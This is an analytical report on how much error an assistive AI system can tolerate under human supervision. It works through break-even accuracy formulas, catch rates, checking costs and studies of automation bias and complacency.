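# How accurate assistive AI must be when a human stays in control

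## What assistive systems do and how a person stays in control

An assistive system proposes or carries out part of a task, and a person can reject, correct or stop what it does. People use many such systems even though they are often wrong.

In automated parking, for example, the driver pulls up near a space and presses a button, and the car steers and brakes itself into the space while the driver watches. The engineering body SAE calls this Level 2, or partial driving automation, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), meaning that the car controls both steering and speed under certain conditions. According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person in the driver's seat is still driving and must supervise constantly, steering or braking whenever safety requires it.

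A search box gives more modest help by suggesting ways to complete a query. When someone types "best star trek" into Google, it offers common and trending completions such as "best star trek series" or "best star trek episodes". Google says the predictions also depend on language and location, so people who type "driving test" in California and in Ontario see different lists. The company acknowledges that its predictions "aren't perfect", but a bad one takes only a glance to dismiss, and the user can still type the query they had in mind.

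Gmail, Google's email program, offers to create calendar entries without the user requesting it. When the software detects calendar-related content in a message, it shows an "Add to calendar" button, and one click creates the entry. Google (2025) launched the feature on the web in March 2025 and extended it to phones in August.

### Four forms of supervision

Supervision is whatever a person does to keep a system's errors from taking effect. It takes four main forms: choosing among suggestions, confirming before an action, watching an action under way and stopping it if necessary, and reviewing a finished result. These forms sort automation by what the person has to do and when, which is more useful for working out how many errors a person can handle than sorting by how much the machine does, as engineers usually do. The best-known scale of the usual kind is Sheridan and Verplank's levels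 of automation, which still influences how organisations think about artificial agents, according to *Human control of AI systems*.

Choosing from a list of suggestions is easy for people who already know what they want. A searcher has the intended query in mind, so a wrong completion is obvious. Choosing is much harder when the person doesn't know the answer, and a list gives little protection unless the person has some independent way to judge which option is right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), raters answered test questions using a list of candidate answers from an AI model, without being shown which candidate the model ranked highest. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was correct, raters who picked from the list found the correct answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

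Confirming means that nothing happens until the person agrees. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built an early example, LookOut, and describes it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The program read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it waited, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit and save. Asking is safer than acting when the guess is wrong, but it interrupts the user even when the guess is right. It also works only if the user reads what they are agreeing to, rather than pressing "yes" out of habit.

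Descriptions of the Gmail button conflict on when users check an event's details. In Google's account, a click opens a panel confirming that the program has already added the event. Tom's Guide's *Gmail just got a huge AI upgrade* describes a sidebar in which users check and edit the details before the program adds the event. The order matters because, in Google's version, users approve an entry before checking its date and time.

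Watching is probably the most demanding form. The person has to keep paying attention while nothing is wrong, notice quickly when something is, and act before the harm occurs. According to Bainbridge, quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, automation leaves its operator two kinds of task: monitoring and taking over. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews several studies showing that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours when watching for rare, unpredictable events. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* notes that operators who take over after a failure can be slower or less accurate than people who never had automation. The evidence on hours of monitoring applies more to flying and motorway driving than to parking, which takes a short time. When parking, the tighter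 limit is how quickly the driver can brake.

People who are required to monitor a system don't always do so. The 2018 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions* states that a driver who fails to monitor the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Its levels describe the role the design expects of a person, which may not be what the person is doing.

Reviewing a finished result removes most of the time pressure, but the person has to find faults in something that looks complete and must still be able to reverse it. The calendar entries that Gmail's button creates are fairly easy to reverse. They include no other guests, so a wrong entry stays on the user's own calendar until the user invites somebody. The actions of software agents that operate web pages are harder to reverse. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that these agents often change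 a page before the user can inspect the result, so a user who is watching the agent ends up reviewing finished actions, whether or not the designer intended this. The paper recommends that the agent show enough of its progress for the user to follow.

There is some reason to prefer systems that pause for human input. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises Kaber and Endsley's ten-level model of automation. Kaber and Endsley found that performance was best at low to intermediate levels. In one of the best arrangements, the person and the machine shared the monitoring, planning and selection of options, and the person made the final decision. Higher levels made people less able to recover from failures, and fully manual control worsened performance and workload.

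### Counting the errors

How often a system is wrong depends on what one counts. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) studied a program that looks for meeting requests in email, and gave an example of each possible outcome. The program should flag "Let's meet 3:30pm on Friday", which is a request, and ignore "We appreciate all the help", which is not. If it flags "Yesterday's meeting was good", that is a false alarm, meaning it acts when it should not. If it ignores "How about lunch? Maybe 1:30?", that is a miss, meaning it fails to act when it should.

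The table gives invented counts for a program of this kind over 10,000 emails, very few of which contain a request.

| | Request in the email | No request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program proposes an entry | 40 | 90 (false alarms) | 130 |
| Program stays silent | 10 (misses) | 9,860 | 9,870 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right (40 plus 9,860 out of 10,000, or 99%). Precision is the share of the program's proposals that were needed (40 out of 130, or 31%). Recall is the share of needed proposals that the program made (40 out of 50, or 80%). So although the program is 99% accurate, about seven in ten of its proposals are wrong, and the user sees only the proposals.

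A program that never proposed anything would be more accurate, at 99.5%, but useless. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes the same point about spam filters in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of the email reaching an inbox is spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through.

The trouble comes from the rarity of the event. Let $b$ be the share of emails that contain a request, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of ordinary emails that set off a false alarm. Then

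$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

In the table, $b$ is 0.005, $r$ is 0.8 and $f$ is about 0.009. If the same program runs on an inbox where half the emails contain requests, with $r$ and $f$ unchanged, its precision rises from 31% to about 99%. Its accuracy falls to about 90%, because it still misses a fifth of the requests and there are now many more of them.

Real figures can be far more lopsided. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates that a test that correctly clears 99% of uninfected donations would raise about 139,000 false alarms a year against 3.7 true positives, assuming one attack a year. Roughly one alarm in 38,000 would be real. Hospital alarms show a similar pattern in practice. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* reports on alarms over 564 patient days. An alarm for cardiac tamponade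 (fluid pressing on the heart) sounded 24 times and was right once, while an alarm for a fast heart rhythm with low blood pressure sounded 221 times and was right about 80% of the time. The two alarms used different rules, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Two systems with the same accuracy can also differ in which errors they make. Kocielnik and colleagues set both versions of their email assistant to 50% accuracy, tuning one to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses. Users were more accepting of the version that avoided misses, though the researchers had expected the opposite. They hypothesize that users recovered more easily from false alarms, because a user can ignore a wrong highlight but has to enter the date and time by hand after a missed request. They tested only one application, and the preference could easily reverse in one where false alarms interrupt people.

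### The accuracy of the person and the system together

All of these measures describe the system alone. Someone deciding whether to use it needs to know how often the person and the system together get the right outcome. As an invented example, suppose one system errs 10 times in 100 and its user catches 8 of the errors, while another errs 5 times in 100 and its user catches 1. The first system leaves 2 uncaught errors and the second leaves 4, even though the second is more accurate.

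People can also reject outputs that were right. If $a$ is the system's accuracy, $c$ the catch rate (the share of its errors that the person stops or corrects in time) and $w$ the share of right outputs that the person wrongly overrides, then, provided the person replaces every error they catch with the right result,

$$\text{joint accuracy} = a(1-w) + (1-a)\,c$$

An assistive system can therefore leave people better or worse off, and experiments have found both. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking the paperwork behind court rulings against people who had not contested a debt claim. Reviewers with the assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports a mine-detection experiment in which participants performed significantly worse with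 an aid that had a high false-alarm rate than they did by hand.

A catch rate estimated from how good people are at the task will usually be too high, because people and systems tend to fail on the same cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, committees of raters without assistance answered 62.5% of the 3,957 questions correctly, but only about 36% of those the model got wrong. With assistance, their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell to between 20% and 22%, while their accuracy on the questions it got right rose. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the list of candidate answers and 64.5% with a method that broke each question into subtasks. According to the paper, these comparisons between conditions do not establish that assistance caused the drop. But automation bias would produce this pattern, since people would be following the model both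 when it was right and when it was wrong.

The loss is not inevitable, because the same model can produce quite different joint accuracy depending on what the person sees. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people the model's top two answers on 122 questions about which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of presenting a fact-checking assistant and got its best result by showing raters the evidence without the assistant's verdict. That raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on the cases where the model's verdict was right and did not reduce it on the others.

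### The claim and its conditions

This report examines the claim that lower accuracy is acceptable when a human is in control. People outside engineering also hold this view. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, patients discussed software that would alert a clinical team to signs of relapse. Those who expected a human to supervise the alerts mostly didn't see false alarms as a problem. One of them reasoned that if the team got in touch, "I can tell them that I'm fine."

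That reasoning holds for false alarms but not for misses, because a relapse that the software fails to detect produces no alert for anyone to question. A person can catch a miss only by looking at the situation itself as well as the system's output. The searcher does this without effort, but the driver of a parking car has to do it deliberately.

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide people's work when automation errs into detecting the error, understanding it and correcting it. Low accuracy is acceptable in an assistive system only if the person notices its errors, can stop them in time and can correct them easily. Search completion easily meets all three conditions. A person has plenty of time to catch a wrong calendar entry and can fix it in seconds, but may not notice it, because a meeting on the wrong Thursday looks just like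 one on the right Thursday. In parking, the driver may see the bollard clearly but still brake too late, and nobody can undo the collision.

How much accuracy a system can give up under these conditions depends on how much its help benefits the user and how much harm its errors do, which the break-even calculation compares. The catch rate in that calculation may itself depend on accuracy. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice critical information and to intervene effectively. Complacency is one likely reason. A catch rate measured on a system that errs once in ten outputs may then be far too high for an improved version that errs once in a thousand.

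## Working out how accurate a system must be

The accuracy an assistive system needs depends on how much its right outputs help and how much its wrong ones harm. In 1999 Horvitz set out the basic comparison for software that decides whether to offer unrequested help.

### When acting is better than waiting

The user either wants the help or doesn't, and the software either acts or waits, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the help, the expected utilities are

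$$\text{acting: } p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

$$\text{waiting: } p\,u(\text{wait, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{wait, unwanted})$$

Only the differences between these utilities matter. Let $B$ be what a wanted action gains compared with waiting, and $C$ what an unwanted action loses compared with waiting. Acting is better when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means when $p$ is above the threshold

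$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+B}$$

In an invented example, a ready-made appointment form saves 10 seconds when the user wants it and takes 5 seconds to close when they don't. The threshold is 5/15, or 33%, so showing the form saves time on average if the guess has more than a 33% chance of being right. If the user is concentrating on something else and loses 20 seconds to an unwanted form, the threshold rises to 67%. Horvitz notes that context can also lower the threshold. An unwanted window is less of a nuisance on a larger screen, and a user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help.

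Designers or users can also set the threshold directly, without estimating utilities. Choosing 80% still implies that an unwanted action is four times as bad as a wanted one is good.

Sometimes it is possible to measure how much time an AI system adds or saves. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) timed an AI reviewer that examined code changes before the automatic tests ran. On average, the review added 5.6 seconds to a sound change and saved 8.8 seconds on a faulty one. It therefore saves time overall only if more than about 39% of incoming changes are faulty (5.6 / (5.6 + 8.8)). The paper presents this as an illustrative estimate for one workload.

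Users may also accept help they don't need. *PRISM* (2026), which applies this kind of threshold to assistants built on language models, separates the probability that a user would accept a proposal from the probability that they need it. In the appointment example, if only half of the users who would accept the form need it, staying silent does half as much harm on average, and the threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

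All of this requires the software's probability estimates to be about right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that overestimates and underestimates both increase losses for a system that either acts alone or hands the case to a person. Suppose, in another invented example, that handing over a case takes 1 minute and a wrong action wastes 20. The system should act only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If it overstates its confidence by 10 points, it will also act on cases where its real chance of being right is 85%. Acting on such a case wastes 3 minutes on average, compared with 1 minute for handing it over.

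### Adding the person who checks

When a person supervises the system, the cost of a wrong output depends on whether they catch it. The calculation then needs these quantities, all measured against doing the task without the system:

- $a$ is the accuracy of the system's outputs.
- $B$ is the benefit of a right output, before subtracting the time spent checking it.
- $v$ is the checking cost, which the person pays on every output.
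- $d$ is the catch rate (written $c$ in the joint-accuracy formula above).
- $c$ is now the cost of correcting a caught error.
- $L$ is the net loss from an uncaught error.

A wrong output costs $c$ if the person catches it and $L$ if they don't, so its average cost apart from checking is

$$E = dc + (1-d)L$$

A right output is then worth $B - v$, and a wrong one costs $v + E$. On average, using the system gains $aB - v - (1-a)E$ per output. Setting this to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

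$$a^* = \frac{v+E}{B+E}$$

This is Horvitz's threshold with $B - v$ as the gain and $v + E$ as the loss.

The formula assumes that every output takes the same effort to check, that the person replaces each caught error with the right result, and that the catch rate doesn't depend on the system's accuracy. It also assumes that the person never rejects a right output and makes no mistakes when working alone. A worked example shows that some of these assumptions matter less than others.

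### A form field filled in advance

Suppose a browser fills in one field of a form, such as a delivery address, and the user checks it before going on. The figures here are invented. A correct entry saves 5 seconds of typing, checking takes 1 second, and clearing a wrong entry takes 2 seconds. An uncaught error takes 60 seconds to sort out later. Typing the entry after catching an error doesn't count as lost time, because the user would have typed it anyway.

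| Case | Checking cost | Catch rate | Loss if uncaught | $E$ | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 s | 95% | 60 s | 4.9 s | 60% |
| User catches every error | 1 s | 100% | 60 s | 2 s | 43% |
| User catches half | 1 s | 50% | 60 s | 31 s | 89% |
| Checking takes longer | 3 s | 95% | 60 s | 4.9 s | 80% |
| An uncaught error costs an hour | 1 s | 95% | 3,600 s | 181.9 s | 98% |

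In the starting case, the browser can be wrong four times in ten and still break even. Human control makes this low accuracy acceptable, but the accuracy required depends heavily on the catch rate. If the user catches only half of the errors and nothing else changes, the browser has to be right about nine times in ten to break even.

Raising the loss from each missed error to an hour has a larger effect. The user still catches 95% of errors, but the other 5% waste so much time that the system must be 98% accurate to break even. A wrong delivery address on an urgent order might cause a loss this large, while the same mistake in a newsletter sign-up does almost no harm. The required accuracy therefore depends on how the system is used, and a vendor cannot quote one figure for every use.

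Relaxing the assumptions changes the starting figure by smaller amounts. If the user wrongly clears 5% of correct entries and retypes them, the break-even accuracy rises from 60% to 62%. If people typing by hand also get 2% of entries wrong, at the same 60 seconds each, it falls to about 53%, because the system is being compared with a less reliable alternative.

### The time it takes to check

Even if the person catches every error and corrects it in no extra time, break-even accuracy can't fall below $v/B$, the ratio of checking time to the time a right output saves. For the form field, this minimum is 20%. Once checking takes as long as doing the task, no level of accuracy makes a checked system worthwhile.

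*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives measured figures for professional work. Experts compared documents from OpenAI models with documents from other experts. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. The paper assumes that the expert reviews the attempt and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough, which is the formula with $E$ equal to zero. Break-even accuracy is therefore 109/404, or about 27%, ignoring the few minutes the model takes.

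The results fall on either side of that figure. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human version 12.5% of the time, and trying the model first would have slowed them to 0.87 times their normal speed. The calculated speed was 1.02 times normal for o4-mini, whose work they preferred 29.1% of the time, and 1.12 times normal for GPT-5, at 39%. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The comparison favors the models because it assumes that reviewers miss nothing.

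*The Checking Problem* (2026) concludes that whether a tool is worth using in a regulated firm depends on how much effort it takes to check the work compared with producing it. Copying fields out of documents is slow to do but quick to check, so a tool can be worth using even if staff review everything. When the work is mostly judgement, checking a decision takes nearly as much effort as making it. The paper recommends asking vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations, because these determine how much effort the review takes.

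### When checking stops paying

The formula so far takes it for granted that the person checks. But checking is itself a choice, and it pays only when errors are common enough. A check costs $v$ every time. It saves $L - c$ when there is an error and the person catches it, so it is worthwhile when the error rate is above

$$\frac{v}{d(L-c)}$$

In the starting case this is 1.8%. The user should type the address if the browser is less than 60% accurate, use the browser and check its entries if it is between 60% and about 98% accurate, and accept its entries unchecked above that.

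*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) finds the same three zones for people reading papers that may contain AI errors: they ignore the least reliable work, verify the middle range and trust the most reliable. The middle zone shrinks as checking takes longer, and it can disappear. For the form field, it disappears when a check takes more than about 4.2 seconds. The user then does best to type the address if the browser is less than 92% accurate, and to trust the browser without checking if it is more accurate than that.

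In practice, people can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls steadily with time. In its example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and leaving it uncaught wastes 600 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong and about 4 minutes when 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error.

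In this model, a more accurate system makes the work faster but the result no more reliable, until the system is good enough that nobody needs to check it. This is because the person rationally spends less time looking for errors as they become rarer. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo finds that uncaught errors drift up or down under other curves. I don't expect real offices to match the model closely, but it is a reason to doubt that making a system more accurate will make the finished work more accurate.

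Skipping the check is safe only if the error rate is that low, and establishing this takes many checks. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit, a user needs to check a number of outputs equal to about 3 divided by that limit, and find no errors. Lijo calculates that his 0.85% limit requires 352 error-free drafts. The form field would require 164 error-free entries.

People who trust a system too much will seem to be doing well because they spend less time checking. If Lijo's worker believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, the worker saves about 12 minutes a task by checking less but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested the direction of this effect on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs drafted by another AI. When he told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, when 30% did, it looked nothing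 up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when he told it the true rate. Lijo notes that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

Under the automation conundrum, a more accurate system can save less time if its user catches fewer errors. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), very accurate output can cost more to verify because inspectors miss rare faults disproportionately often. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. In the form-field example, the browser saves about 3.0 seconds per entry at 90% accuracy and a 95% catch rate. If its accuracy rises to 95% but the user's catch rate drops to 50%, it saves only 2.2 seconds.

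### Tasks with several steps

A single accuracy figure is a poor guide when a system takes many actions in sequence, because one early mistake can make all the later steps useless. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 30 steps without error only about 21% of the time. Having a person check every step would prevent this wasted work but might take longer than doing the task by hand.

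In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate when users should check an agent's work. They watched eight people supervise software agents. The participants typically looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Their model adds up the expected time for each of these stages and chooses the checkpoints that minimize the total. In one five-step example with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, a user who has verified the first step should check after the second and third steps, and then not until the end.

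In a test with 48 participants, checkpoints placed this way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The agents were simulated with fixed accuracy, and the model assumes that outputs are clearly right or wrong. This assumption suits filling a shopping basket better than choosing a hotel, where participants in the earlier study sometimes couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake.

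### Why quality can fall when every choice is sensible

The person who decides whether to check an AI system's output often isn't the one who bears most of the loss if it's wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs how success, failure and effort affect them personally, while the employer judges the outcome by its own stakes. The paper calls the outcome's value to the employer "worker quality".

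Whether a worker delegates to the AI and checks its output depends on how efficiently they work by hand and how reliably they find the AI's errors. A worker who is poor at finding errors delegates without checking if they are slow by hand, and does the work themselves if they are quick. Workers who are good enough at finding errors delegate and check. In the basic model, delegating everything or nothing is always best, so a small change in ability can switch a worker from one way of working to another.

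The paper's illustrative settings show how delegating to AI can lower quality. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. For a worker who is poor at finding errors and would spend 2 units of effort doing the task by hand, delegating without checking saves those 2 units and loses 1.4 from the lower success rate, so the worker benefits. The employer loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and saves only 0.6 in effort cost.

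This worker breaks even on unchecked delegation when the AI is right 61% of the time, but the employer breaks even only at 73%. If the AI is right 65% of the time, it is sensible for the worker to delegate without checking, but doing so leaves the employer worse off.

A more accurate AI can lower the success rate. Suppose a quicker worker, for whom the task takes 1.2 units of effort by hand, is also poor at finding errors. When the AI is 65% accurate, the worker does the task by hand because delegating would lose 1.4 units, more than the effort it saves. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7 units, so the worker switches and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find that a modest improvement in a worker's ability to check can do similar harm, because the worker may start delegating before they can check well enough to justify it.

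The result reverses if the slower worker is good at finding errors. With that ability set high (1 on the paper's scale) and the other settings unchanged, the worker would delegate and catch about 59% of the AI's errors. Success would rise to about 80%, better than either the worker or the AI alone. If worker and employer had the same stakes, access to the AI could not lower quality in this model. The model also suggests a remedy: rewarding checking where the employer can observe it.

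Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when using the AI, but took about a third less time with the AI. This fits the pattern of faster and slightly worse work, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance. The paper presents the exercise as an illustration of how to use such data.

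### Objections to the calculation

A general objection to using a single break-even figure is that it adds together gains and losses that fall on different people, such as the worker and the employer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow, because the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result, which pushes firms to use systems without checking them. Calculating a separate figure for each party exposes the conflict but doesn't settle whose figure should prevail, particularly when the losses fall on third parties who never agreed to the arrangement.

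*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to current software agents, with separate terms for interruption, questions, wrong actions and loss of privacy. But it argues that authorization can't be another term in the comparison, because a large enough benefit would then justify acting without permission. The agent must first rule out what it may not do, then compare the remaining options.

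An average loss can also hide rare, much larger ones. The 60-second loss in the form example could be the average of 99 errors that each waste 24 seconds and one that wastes an hour. A sample of 100 uncaught errors would have a 37% chance of containing none of the hour-long ones. The tester would then estimate the loss at 24 seconds and the break-even accuracy at 51% instead of 60%. *GDPval*, which tests professional tasks, likewise acknowledges that its estimated savings leave out losses from catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The calculation can include a separate, very large loss for such cases, but the result then depends almost entirely on how likely they are, which few tests are big enough to measure.

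The formula can often be used without knowing exactly how much harm an error does, although not knowing this is probably the most common complaint. It can instead be solved for what Lijo calls the "break-even defect cost", the loss per uncaught error at which a tool stops being worth using. He applies it to a study of consultants who used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those who were also given an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but were right 60.0% of the time instead of 84.5%. The AI was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. A manager who can't put a figure on the harm from a wrong recommendation to a client may still be sure that it outweighs 47 minutes of work.

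The same approach works for the form field. If the browser is 90% accurate and the user catches 95% of its errors, it is worth using as long as an uncaught error loses the user less than about 11 minutes. Most people could say whether a wrong address would lose them more or less time than that. If the user catches only half of the errors, the limit drops to 68 seconds. The catch rate therefore needs a careful estimate, even though a rough guess at the time lost may be enough.

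## Measuring how many errors people catch

People can't report their own catch rate, because they don't know about the errors they missed. A tester can measure it by planting errors in the work and counting the ones people stop or correct.

### Planting known errors

Suppose a company uses software to read invoices and enter the amounts, and wants to know how well its staff check those entries. A tester changes some correct entries to wrong ones, mixes them into the day's work and records what the staff do with each. Before the company pays anything, the tester corrects any planted errors the staff missed.

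The planted errors should resemble the system's own. If the software sometimes reads a 1 as a 7 on an invoice, the tester should plant that mistake rather than an absurd amount that anyone would notice. The test should also include invoices that the software failed to flag, because people who are good at rejecting wrong entries may still overlook what the software leaves out.

Staff shouldn't know when a test is under way, because they would probably check more carefully until it ended. The company can tell them that it runs tests without saying when. Airports do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage.

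Planted errors also need to be about as rare as real ones, because people are worse at finding things that seldom occur. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), people searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A realistic test is slow because errors are rare. If the tester plants one error per 100 invoices, the staff must check 6,000 invoices to see 60 planted errors, which takes 50 hours at 30 seconds each. Planting an error in every fourth invoice would cut this to two hours, but the staff would probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in normal work.

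If staff catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. That range is still wide. In the form-field example, the break-even accuracy would be about 86% with a catch rate of 63%, and 75% with a catch rate of 84%.

The interval is also valid only if the 60 results are independent, which they won't be if some people check everything and others check nothing. Suppose 20 people were each given three planted errors, and 15 of them caught all three while 5 caught none. The catch rate is still 75%, but there are only 20 independent results, so the interval widens to between 53% and 89%. Testing more people is then more useful than giving the same people more errors.

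The tester has to count wrongful rejections too, since someone who rejects every entry catches every error. If about 5,900 of the 6,000 entries are right and the staff wrongly reject 2% of those, they lose nearly 120 good entries while catching the 45 planted errors and some real ones. Someone has to check the rejected entries to find out which were right.

Tests need to count noticed errors separately from corrected ones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise Magentic-UI, a software agent that operates web pages. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The catch rate would be 50% if a test counted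 noticed errors, but zero if it counted corrections.

The last part of the test is to give the same cases to people working without the system. If those without it get 54 of the 60 right and those using it get 45, the system probably caused some of its users' mistakes. If those without it get only 40 right, the cases were hard and the users did comparatively well. For a car that parks itself, testers also have to time the driver's braking.

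### How reliable an aid must be to help

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 comparisons from earlier studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid to find how reliable an aid must be before it helps. Reliability here means the share of all cases in which the aid was right, which earlier sections call accuracy.

Researchers scored each comparison of performance with and without an aid by whether people did significantly better with it, significantly worse, or neither. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

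The US Federal Aviation Administration later commissioned a similar analysis to judge its Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, each calculated as the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. An effect size of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

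Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Precision and hit rate (recall) were not statistically significant predictors.

The 65% figure depends heavily on a few experiments. All nine negative results came from two studies by the same research group, in which people flew a simulated aircraft while the aid monitored something else. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies there would be no crossover, because every other study found no effect or a benefit. Aids of nearly the same reliability also had very different effects. One that was 64% reliable had an effect of −0.78 for people operating unmanned aircraft, while another that was 67% reliable had an effect of 3.23 in a visual search task.

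Both analyses mostly cover alerts and diagnoses, such as warnings of conflicting aircraft or weapons in luggage. They include only experiments in which people could see the underlying information themselves and knew the aid could be wrong. There is little reason to expect the same threshold for a program that drafts contracts, or for users who believe the system is always right.

Even the Conflict Probe's reliability depended on how the analysts counted the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored. It was above the whole interval when they gave the software credit for all of these pairs, and below the whole interval when they gave it none. Crediting every pair is too generous, because a controller gains little from silence about two aircraft that were never going to meet. But some silences do reassure the controller, so giving no credit is too harsh.

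Recent work on AI advice suggests the threshold can be much lower. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate and wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. If those effects were the same at every level of reliability, the advice would improve average accuracy once it was right more than 38% of the time. They probably wouldn't be, since people who keep receiving bad advice learn to ignore it. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful.

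The 65% or 70% figure is therefore useful mainly as a warning. An alerting system below that figure needs good evidence that it helps users, and one above it can still make things worse if users have other work to do.

### What people miss when they rely on a system

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known monitoring experiment. Participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions. They were supposed to step in when the system missed one. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

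Participants caught 82% of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. People caught nearly all the malfunctions when watching the gauges was their only task, so poor eyesight or badly designed gauges don't explain the low figure. With other things to do, they apparently stopped looking at a part of the display that seemed not to need their attention.

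*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) added a comparison with unaided people. Students flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that announced important events. On the six events the computer failed to announce, students with it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students also followed the computer's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted the computer and the students had learned in training that the instruments were always right.

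The two kinds of mistake need different tests. A student who misses an unannounced event has stopped watching the instruments, but one who follows a wrong recommendation may have either not looked at them or looked and believed the computer instead. The term "automation bias" covers both kinds of mistake, but making the instruments easier to read would help only some of these students.

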